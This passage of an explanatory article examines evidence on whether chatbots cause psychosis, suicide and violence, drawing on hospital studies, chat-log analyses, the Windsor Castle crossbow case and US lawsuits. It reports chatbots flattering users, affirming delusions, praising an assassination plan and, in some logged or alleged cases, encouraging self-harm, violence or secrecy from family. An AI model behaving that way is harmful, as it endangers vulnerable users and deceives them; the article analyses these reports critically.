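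OpenAI's figures describe what people write, and writing about suicide is different from attempting it. For some users, the conversation may have been a way to get help. OpenAI could randomly assign users to different versions of ChatGPT and compare how often signs of crisis appear in their messages. That would show whether one version led to more such messages, but not whether it led to more deaths.

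### American hospital records

Bergson and colleagues improved on the Danish study in some ways. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and divided them into three groups. The first had used chatbots in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, which the researchers called AI psychosis. The second had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The third had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

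| | AI psychosis (28 patients) | Harmless use (17) | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |

Patients with AI psychosis were much more likely to be in their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of illness may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that such people are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. Her explanation also fits reverse causation, in which early symptoms lead people to use chatbots. Clinicians may also take a fuller history at a first episode than at later ones, and so learn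 more about a patient's chatbot use.

Most of these patients had not been mentally healthy beforehand, and nearly nine in ten had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The study therefore provides little evidence that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic.

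The researchers put patients in the first group only if their notes suggested that chatbots had worsened their psychosis, so comparing the three groups cannot show whether chatbots have this effect. A fair test would group patients by how much they used chatbots and then compare how ill they became.

The timing of the cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But that period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. ChatGPT's growing popularity and doctors' growing interest could account for the excess.

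Bergson and colleagues calculate a prevalence of 0.013% and say that it converges with OpenAI's figures, but the numbers are not comparable. The 0.013% is the share of mental health patients with a recorded case over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and of messages in a week.

Literature reviews do not fill these gaps. A paper by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, published in *JMIR Mental Health* in autumn 2026, links heavy chatbot use to worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. Dupré (2026) covered it in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, under a headline saying chatbots appear to be causing serious harm. But the paper draws on existing research, so it cannot establish causation where the original studies did not. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes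 that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

### What chat logs add

Chat logs give details about exposure that hospital notes lack. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained a sign of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

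The first figure partly reflects a broad definition, which counts summarising what the user has just said. Interpreting it also requires a comparison with people who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no delusions. Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in nearly all their chatbot's conversations with ordinary British adults. If harmless conversations contain as much sycophancy as harmful ones, sycophancy alone cannot explain who becomes deluded.

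The logs give clearer evidence that chatbots follow a user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. But the proposed mechanism also requires the chatbot's replies to influence the user's beliefs. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or the most attached users may have been more romantic and more talkative.

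Researchers can test chatbots' replies without putting anyone at risk. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories, then tested how current chatbots continued them. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. In a study summarised in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, three versions of ChatGPT all had high rates of replies that were not fully appropriate, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. Such tests can show which models are more likely to endorse a delusion, but not how the replies affect the people who read them.

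The most serious exchanges in the logs concern violence and suicide. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper reports that they encouraged violence in 17% of cases in one passage and in one-third of cases in others.

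One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. That person had also written about killing OpenAI employees, believing the company was committing genocide against sentient AIs. The log contains the person's beliefs, their stated intentions and the chatbot's replies in order, which is far more than a hospital note contains. But it cannot show what the person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

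## The Windsor Castle intruder and causation in a single case

An English criminal court has examined both a chat log and the act that followed it. Shortly after eight on Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, then dropped the weapon and surrendered, and nobody was hurt. He had created an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai on the companion app Replika. Over the previous three weeks he had exchanged 5,280 messages with it, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023).

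Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, to possessing an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill. The fullest public account is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), in which the judge dated Chail's preparations, quoted some of the messages and weighed six days of psychiatric evidence.

### The order of events

The dates below come from Hilliard. The chatbot's reply of 17 December, which he did not quote, comes from the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

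| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chail visits Amritsar, where British troops massacred Indians in 1919, and is angry about what happened there |
| Early 2021 | He forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly as revenge |
| February to April 2021 | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, without success |
| About April | He starts to believe he is a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in the Star Wars films |
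| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow, having earlier looked for a gun on the dark web |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| Early December | He buys a ladder and a spray that masks human scent |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die; the chatbot replies that his purpose is to live |
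| 13 December | He asks if he is mad, delusional or insecure; the chatbot says it doesn't think so |
| 17 December | He says his purpose is to assassinate the Queen; the chatbot replies, "That's very wise" |
| 21 December | He records a video announcing the killing |
| 22 December | He asks if he can act earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassures him; he books a train to Windsor |
| 24 December | He says he will die tomorrow; the chatbot says it would never let that happen, but agrees they will be united in death |
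| 25 December | He sends out the video at 08:06 and surrenders about four minutes later |

So before Chail opened the app, he had chosen his target, tried to get a job that would bring him closer to her and bought a weapon. The video, the train ticket and the journey came afterwards. The ladder and the spray could date from before or after 2 December, and Hilliard gives no date for the mask.

A dated purchase is firmer evidence than Chail's journal, which he kept as a draft email and could rewrite. One psychiatrist thought he had altered parts of it to make the plan look older. The evidence for why he made the job applications is largely what he told a psychiatrist in March 2023, though Hilliard was sure that this account was true.

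The start of the illness is the hardest event to place in time. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, was sure he had not been when he applied for the jobs, and thought the psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest. Chail may therefore have been ill when he bought the crossbow and throughout his time on Replika.

### An aim that came first

Several signs that Chail intended to kill the Queen date from before 2 December, which suggests that the chatbot did not give him the idea. Hilliard concluded that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and that the idea was not a product of mental illness. Some of the evidence does not depend on what Chail said about his motives. He had already looked up Christmas at Sandringham, one of the Queen's homes, and then bought a crossbow.

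A cause cannot come after its effect, so we can reject this claim from the dates alone, without knowing what Chail would have done if he had not used the app.

### Encouragement, and a reason to stop

It is harder to say whether the chatbot strengthened his resolve. The best evidence would be signs that Chail was wavering and became more determined after its replies, and there is some. Lee (2023) reported in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* that when Chail asked whether he had to try, the chatbot answered "you have to". When he said he was an assassin, it said it was impressed.

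Two psychiatrists who disagreed about his illness both thought such replies could have affected him, but neither said they had changed what he did. Dr Brown, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, believed he had been psychotic, and that loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, saw no psychosis but thought the chatbot "may have served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions.

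Chail told Brown that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big" motive. The app seems to have added only part of that motive, because he believed Sarai was the same being as a female voice he had heard since childhood.

The chatbot also seems to have influenced him in the opposite direction. In a police interview two months after his arrest, Chail said that while hiding in the castle grounds he had remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and had decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted this. Chail's account is open to doubt, because he had sent out the video only minutes earlier and twice told the officer that he was there to kill the Queen. Dr Hafferty, a psychiatrist instructed by the defence, doubted that Chail would have tried to kill her. He thought Chail had expected the guards to shoot him first, according to The Independent's *Teen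 who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*.

But the claim that Sarai motivated Chail also depends heavily on his own account. Anyone who accepts his word that the chatbot drew him towards the castle has to take seriously his word that it helped to stop him there. The record is consistent with two opposite conclusions about the chatbot's overall effect. If Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app, and would have gone through with the attack but for that one remark, its overall effect was to prevent an attack. If he would have stayed at home without its encouragement, it put an armed man in the castle grounds.

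### Nobody else to tell

The chatbot might also have done harm by taking the place of someone who would have talked Chail out of it. Supporting this would require evidence that he used to confide in a particular person, or was close to doing so. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, and the only other listener he mentioned was a horse in a field.

Still, he was already secretive three weeks before he joined Replika, when he had the crossbow sent to a workplace rather than his home. His twin sister had left for university in 2020, and Blackwood described him as isolated and lonely. Without Sarai, he might have told nobody what he was planning.

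The claim is stronger if the comparison is with a more responsible chatbot. On 13 December, Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional. This was an obvious moment to suggest that he see a doctor, but the chatbot reassured him. If he did surrender because of something Sarai had said, a firmer objection might have stopped him sooner. Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, uses Chail's case in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, to warn of a "closed loop", in which a lonely person talks to a chatbot and hears no opposing view.

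Chail's own guesses don't settle the matter. In the early hours of Christmas Day he wrote that not a lot could have stopped him. Fourteen months later he told Brown that he would probably not have committed the offence if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him the job.

### More than a diary

The most sceptical reading is that the chatbot only recorded a plan Chail had already made. If so, its replies should have had no effect on what he thought or did. His journal is a useful comparison because he also confided the plan to it, but the journal was a draft email and couldn't reply. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that chatbots are unusual among the tools people think with because they can hold a person's ideas, as a notebook does, while also affirming and developing them, as a companion would.

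Some of Chail's actions fit the chatbot's replies, but it is hard to tell whether the replies influenced them. On 22 December the chatbot reassured him about acting early, and he booked his ticket the same day. But he had been looking up Christmas since September and acted on Christmas Day, so the reply may not have changed the date. He also wrote that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. The Queen usually spent Christmas at Sandringham but stayed at Windsor that year, according to the BBC's *Jaswant Singh Chail*. The chatbot may have influenced where he went, or he may have learned the Queen's plans from the news.

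The replies were clearly part of his thinking, so "only recorded" is wrong about his state of mind. It could still be right about the act if he would have gone to the castle anyway.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Much of the disagreement about this case comes from using "cause" in different senses. Suppose a shelf that can hold 20 kg breaks under five 5 kg boxes. Each box was a necessary cause, because the shelf would have held the other four. None was a sufficient cause, because no box would have broken the shelf by itself. A single 25 kg box would have been sufficient. If there were six 5 kg boxes, none would be necessary, since any five would break the shelf, but each would be a contributing cause, because it added to the load.

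Sarai was not a sufficient cause of the break-in. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) points out that companion apps have millions of users, and very few of them set out to kill anyone. Chail had his aim and his crossbow before he used Sarai, so the chatbot was not necessary for either. Whether it was necessary for the journey to Windsor is unknown. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites Chail as someone who may have acted because of both a mental illness and a chatbot. That could mean that neither would have been enough without the other, as with the five boxes. It could also mean that his illness and his grievance would have been enough, and that the chatbot, like a sixth box, was not needed.

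The psychiatrists' cautious wording supports calling the chatbot a possible contributing cause. The visit to Amritsar, the failed job applications and Star Wars may also have contributed.

More messages would not settle which kind of cause the chatbot was. The log shows that the chatbot praised Chail's plan, whereas a log in which the plan never came up could have ruled out encouragement. But like the logs of delusional conversations, it cannot show what Chail would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

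Even Chail's state of mind at the time was unclear from the log. Blackwood read the messages and found very little sign of psychosis, but Hafferty thought the way Chail talked to Sarai about angels was not rational.

### What the judge decided

Hilliard made no finding on whether the chatbot had caused or contributed to the crime. He did not need to, because Chail had admitted the offences and the judge had to decide how responsible he was for them. He treated Chail's belief that he was talking to an angel through the app as a delusion and gave it weight as evidence of psychosis. On the treason charge, he reduced the sentence from 80 months to 66 because of mental disorder, before the discount for pleading guilty. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The total sentence was nine years in custody, starting in hospital, and a further five on licence.

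In his own conclusions, the only effect on Chail's actions that Hilliard attributed to something the chatbot said was the decision to surrender.

English law can punish encouragement without proof that it made a difference. Hall explains that under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of encouraging a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. A human who had sent Sarai's messages, intending to encourage the attack, might therefore have faced prosecution whether or not the messages influenced Chail. A chatbot cannot commit an offence, and Hall thinks current terrorism law would rarely, if ever, apply to the people who made one.

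### How others told the story

News reports gave the encouragement much more prominence. The prosecution had highlighted the messages in court and shared them with journalists, so reporters had striking quotations that Hilliard later left out. Melley (2023) mentioned the chatbot in the opening sentence of *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, but also reported that Chail had thought about the killing since adolescence. The BBC said Sarai had "spurred on" Chail, but also reported Sarai's part in his surrender.

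Chail bought the crossbow more than five weeks before Sarai called his purpose wise. Gizmodo's *Man Whose AI ‘Girlfriend’ Encouraged Him to Assassinate Queen Elizabeth II* got the order wrong when it reported, attributing this to the prosecutor, that he began to form a plan only after that message. LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* correctly reported that he began planning before he became ill.

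Research papers have repeated the mistake. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which uses real cases to design tests of chatbots, says that Sarai strengthened Chail's progression "from ideation to planning". *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) says that he attempted the assassination "after" the chatbot called his plan very wise. That is true, but a reader who doesn't know about the crossbow will probably take it as an explanation of the attempt. The same passage lists his case alongside suicides and killings that have led to lawsuits.

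Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism*, describes Chail's case as the only confirmed one of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise himself towards political violence. The conversations are confirmed, but Chail had decided to kill the Queen months before he created the chatbot, Sarai, and no one has established that he would have stayed away from Windsor without it.

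## Lawsuits over suicides and killings after chatbot use

Hilliard could sentence Chail without deciding what the chatbot had caused. An American civil jury hearing a claim over a death has to decide this, because a company owes damages only for harm it caused. The plaintiff, the person suing, has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

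By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). As of early December, no suit over a death after chatbot use appears to have produced a verdict or even a ruling on expert evidence about causation.

### But-for cause, substantial factor and foreseeability

If Marek sued the chatbot's developer over his lost house, he would have to show that the developer did something wrong, such as releasing a model it knew to be sycophantic, and that this caused his loss. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether he would still have the house if the developer had behaved properly. Behaving properly might have meant releasing a candid chatbot rather than none at all. If Marek would have been just as determined to borrow after using a candid chatbot, he would lose.

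The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two fires merge and burn down a barn that either would have destroyed, each person who lit one can say that the barn would have burned anyway. Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for such cases. Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so in most cases jurors still have to answer the but-for question. A claim over a chatbot that only added to already sufficient causes, as may have happened with Chail, would usually fail.

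The plaintiff must also prove proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrong, usually ones the defendant could have foreseen. If lightning had struck Marek's workshop while he was inside, the flattery would be a but-for cause of his injuries, because he would never have rented the place without it. But it would not be a proximate cause, because lightning is not one of the risks that make flattery dangerous. OpenAI has raised foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

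A Texas case shows how hard it can be to prove but-for cause after a suicide. *Plaintiffs are Tasked with Proving “But For” Causation to Establish Defendant's Negligence* describes a clinic that diagnosed a 14-year-old girl with depression without a full assessment, then renewed her antidepressant without seeing her. She died by suicide about two weeks after the renewal. A jury found two of the clinic's staff responsible, but in 2022 the Texas Supreme Court reversed the verdict. The parents' psychiatric expert had testified that a better evaluation would have led to treatment that prevented her death. But he could not identify which treatment would have worked, and he accepted she might have died even with proper care. The girl had never told anyone she was suicidal and had refused counselling. Two judges dissented because they thought the jury was entitled to believe the expert.

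Families who sue chatbot companies often have evidence these parents did not have. In many of their cases, the user told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, so the log shows what the company could have detected, but not what the user would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation or sent for help.

### When the last act is the victim's own

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain, so someone who had earlier wronged the person was not liable for the death. Hospitals and jails are one exception, because they have a duty to protect the people in their custody.

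Another exception covers a wrong that leaves someone unable to resist the impulse to die. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a careless defendant could be liable for a suicide only in that situation. If the defendant had meant to cause serious distress, it was enough that their conduct was a substantial factor in the death. Some courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable.

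The second exception resembles the EU's condition of impaired decision-making but requires a much more severe impairment. It also creates a difficulty for families, because the more evidence they produce that someone had lost control, the easier it is for a company to blame an illness that began before the chats. Such an illness is not a defence in itself, since the law generally holds wrongdoers liable even when their victims were unusually vulnerable. The company would have to persuade jurors that the illness would have led to the death without the chatbot.

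When one person kills another, the killer's crime can break the chain in a similar way, unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

### Experts and the probability of causation

Plaintiffs' lawyers in California have stated as fact the general causation claim, that chatbots can cause this kind of harm at all. In a motion to have eight cases managed together, which appears alongside the order granting it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026), they assert that chatbots like ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They blame features such as sycophancy, humanlike mannerisms, a lasting memory and constant availability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) warns that the motion is a partisan presentation. The psychiatric records from Denmark and Tennessee do not establish the lawyers' claims.

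At a trial, expert witnesses would have to support that claim and then the specific claim about the person who died. The judge first decides whether jurors may hear them. In federal court, the side that calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. California judges can also exclude speculative opinions. A psychiatrist who read a chat log and concluded that the chatbot caused a death would have to explain why an existing illness or a recent breakup was not enough to cause it.

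In cases about drugs and chemicals, experts often rely on relative risk (RR), the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among comparable people who were not. Suppose that over a year 30 in every 100,000 chatbot users die by suicide, compared with 10 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk is 3. Of the 30 deaths among users, 10 would have happened anyway and 20 would not, so a death picked at random from the 30 has a 67% chance of being one that the chatbot caused. More generally, for every death expected without the exposure there are RR deaths with it, and RR − 1 of them are extra. The probability of causation is therefore

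(RR − 1) / RR.

The formula gives one half when the relative risk is 2. Above 2, the exposure is more likely than not to have caused the harm. That is the civil standard of proof, so some American courts use 2 as a benchmark. In the invented trial of people with business ideas, 50 chatbot users and 30 search-engine users borrowed against their homes. The relative risk was 1.67, so the formula gives 40%, the lower end of the range calculated for that trial.

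No study appears to have estimated a relative risk of suicide, killing or psychosis for chatbot users, so nobody can yet apply the formula to these cases.

Even with such a figure, the formula works only if the two groups are comparable, and people who confide in a chatbot may already be more troubled than those who don't. If chatbots prevent some deaths and cause others, the result is only a minimum, as in the trial of business ideas. A long study can also miss deaths that a chatbot brings forward, because someone who dies in the first year instead of the sixth still counts as one death over ten years.

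Using a relative risk of 2 as the benchmark can also produce unfair results. In the earlier calculation, chatbots raised suicides by 5%, causing 4,500 of 94,500 deaths a year. The relative risk would be 1.05 and the probability of causation less than 5%, so every family that relied on the statistic alone would lose. If the relative risk were 2.1, they could all win, although nearly half the deaths would have happened anyway.

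A relative risk also averages over very different conversations, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. A user whom a chatbot encouraged to die may have faced a far greater risk than this average.

Families may argue that they don't need such a figure. If a man talked his friend into suicide, jurors would consider what he said, how his friend responded and what happened next. They wouldn't need to know whether having friends raises the risk of suicide in general. The Texas judges rejected the psychiatrist's opinion because he was guessing about one girl, and did not require population statistics. This argument is stronger where a chatbot allegedly encouraged a particular act than where it allegedly produced a psychosis, because the second claim is more like a claim about a drug's side effects.

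### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She gave her account to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) and attached the main ruling in the case.

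The ruling summarises her allegations. Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, what it would say if he could "come home right now". It replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died about an hour afterwards.

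The timing links the chatbot's words to the act much more closely than in Chail's case. But the ruling also quotes an earlier exchange in which Garcia's son promised the same character that he would keep living so they could be together. As with Sarai, the attachment may have given him a reason to live at one time and to die at another. At a trial, the defence could have argued that the conditions his therapist diagnosed were an independent cause of his death. Garcia's lawyers could have replied that the app had caused those conditions too.

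On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The companies had filed motions to dismiss, which ask a judge to end a case before anyone presents evidence. To decide such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a plausible legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

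She did decide some questions of law that affect later cases. She held that, on the facts alleged, the companies owed a duty of care even though they never had custody of Sewell, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The app counted as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

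The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticises the court for giving little reasoning for some of these conclusions. The court accepted the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since she was not using the app herself. He also thinks evidence about the companies' safety work could have changed several conclusions later in the case.

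That evidence was never tested in court, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit.

The Garcia settlement is not evidence of whether the app caused Sewell's death, because either side can have reasons to settle a case it would probably win. A company with an 80% chance of winning at trial, but facing $50 million in damages if it lost and $5 million in legal fees either way, would save money on average by settling for less than $15 million. It might pay more to keep its internal emails out of court. A family with a strong case might also settle to avoid years of litigation.

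### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes their case alongside Garcia's.

The family's complaint says that Adam came to confide in ChatGPT about suicide, and that the chatbot validated his despair and discouraged him from talking to his mother about it. It then allegedly helped him plan his death and offered to draft a suicide note. The family argues that this was a foreseeable result of a design meant to keep people talking.

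In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam's full chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. OpenAI does not dispute that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but the two sides disagree about how those conversations affected him.

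The earlier suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites mean that his risk was already raised, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, so this history doesn't show that he would have died that April anyway. OpenAI's claim that he breached its terms concerns who was to blame, and doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

The 100 referrals are more useful evidence. If Adam saw that many and still died, suggesting help more often, with no other change, might not have saved him. However, the family's main complaint is that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. To answer that, OpenAI would need to show that he would have died even if the chatbot had refused to continue or had urged him to tell her. The family, who have the burden of proof, would need to show that he probably would have lived. An expert who said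 only that a safer chatbot would have opened paths to help could face the same objection as the psychiatrist in Texas.

No court has made a finding on the cause of Adam's death. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped his parents' case with 11 others against OpenAI, although the Raines opposed this. It paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them. Grouping lets one judge handle questions that the cases share, which could include general causation, but each family would still have to prove specific causation separately. The decision to group the cases was not a ruling on whether the claims are true.

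### Two deaths and two causal questions

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Connecticut. Both estates sued OpenAI in December, hers in a California state court and his in a federal court. The state court grouped her case with 11 others.

The estates allege that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions over several months. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his estate's complaint, which says that the chatbot told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The complaint also says that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. The estate will have to prove this allegation, which follows the but-for test.

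The complaint also includes details that could help the defence. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, it describes Soelberg as more than ready to believe what ChatGPT told him, and mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol. He might have had a psychotic episode without the chatbot. That would not settle the case over his mother's death, because ChatGPT could have given him the belief that she was his enemy. If he would otherwise have feared strangers or the government, she might have lived.

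In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way in the state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm. He added that the risks OpenAI knew about might also differ.

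The same conversations could have caused either death without causing the other. Without them, Soelberg might still have killed himself but left his mother unharmed. Or the chatbot might have affected his suicidal impulses only through the killing, in which case his death would have resulted from hers.

This ruling provides even less evidence about causation than the one in Garcia's case. Conway considered whether the allegations, if true, would amount to valid claims, while Seeborg decided only whether two courts could handle related cases at the same time. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Soelberg's estate, accurately lists the decision on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but readers could take that to mean a judge had found merit in the case.

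### Claims with different tests

Most of these suits combine several legal claims, and each asks jurors to imagine a different alternative.

| Claim | The imagined alternative | What the plaintiff must show about causation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company takes reasonable care | The death would probably not have happened |
| Defective design | The chatbot lacks the defect, for instance because it flatters less | The defect was a cause of the death |
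| Failure to warn | The company gives an adequate warning | Someone would have acted on the warning and so prevented the death |
| Consumer protection, brought by a family | The company does not deceive | The deception caused an actual loss |
| Consumer protection, brought by a state | Often none | Often nothing about any individual |

A design claim can spare the family from proving that the company was careless. In California, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, but only after the plaintiff has proved that the design caused the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) also notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear how widely they will apply product law to chatbots.

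A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a warning would have changed what its reader did, rather than on whether the chatbot influenced the user. In Florida the claim fails if the plaintiff never read the warnings the company did give, or already knew the risks. It may be hard to show that a warning would have changed what a delusional adult did. A parent who would have deleted the app if warned has a simpler argument.

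The consumer claim in Garcia's case depended on what her son Sewell believed. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged that he thought the characters were real people. But she had not specifically alleged that he thought the app's "therapists" were licensed, so any deception about this might not have affected him.

Some families also rely on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that four of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion plead negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness. The motion cites California's law against aiding a suicide. A family that proved the company broke this law would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

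### Eight states sue

State governments can avoid much of this. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. The states say the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Florida had sued in June. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, along with parental controls and break reminders.

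Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summed up her case as "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans". A state could win on the second accusation without proving the first, because consumer fraud laws such as those of Iowa and Arizona apply whether or not a deceptive practice misled or damaged anyone. If OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe and knew otherwise, the state would not need to prove that any user acted differently. Under the EU's ban, an authority also has to show at least a likely link from the technique to distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to significant harm.

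In the Texas case, one of the judges who ruled against the parents suggested a similar solution, pointing out that a medical board could hold careless doctors to account without proving that they caused a death. The states' suits could hold chatbot companies to account in the same way, but a win on deception alone would not establish that ChatGPT had led anyone to suicide or violence. A settlement would not establish this either, even one as large as the $18 billion that Meta had recently agreed to pay over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

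Days later, on 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that also represented Garcia, announced three more private suits, all against OpenAI. One is over the death of a 15-year-old.

The suits could also produce evidence that researchers have been unable to get. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and the California plaintiffs expect this to cover terabytes of data. If OpenAI has ever compared signs of crisis among users randomly given different versions of ChatGPT, the results would be far more direct evidence on general causation than any single chat log. Each family would still have to prove what happened in its own case.

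## A television series and a social network: measuring effects on rare harms

Nobody can yet estimate the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users, because a trial to measure it would be unethical. Researchers who study television and social media have the same problem. When they can't choose who sees something, they look for a natural experiment, an event that changed many people's exposure on a known date for reasons unrelated to those people's health.

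### Youth suicides after *13 Reasons Why*

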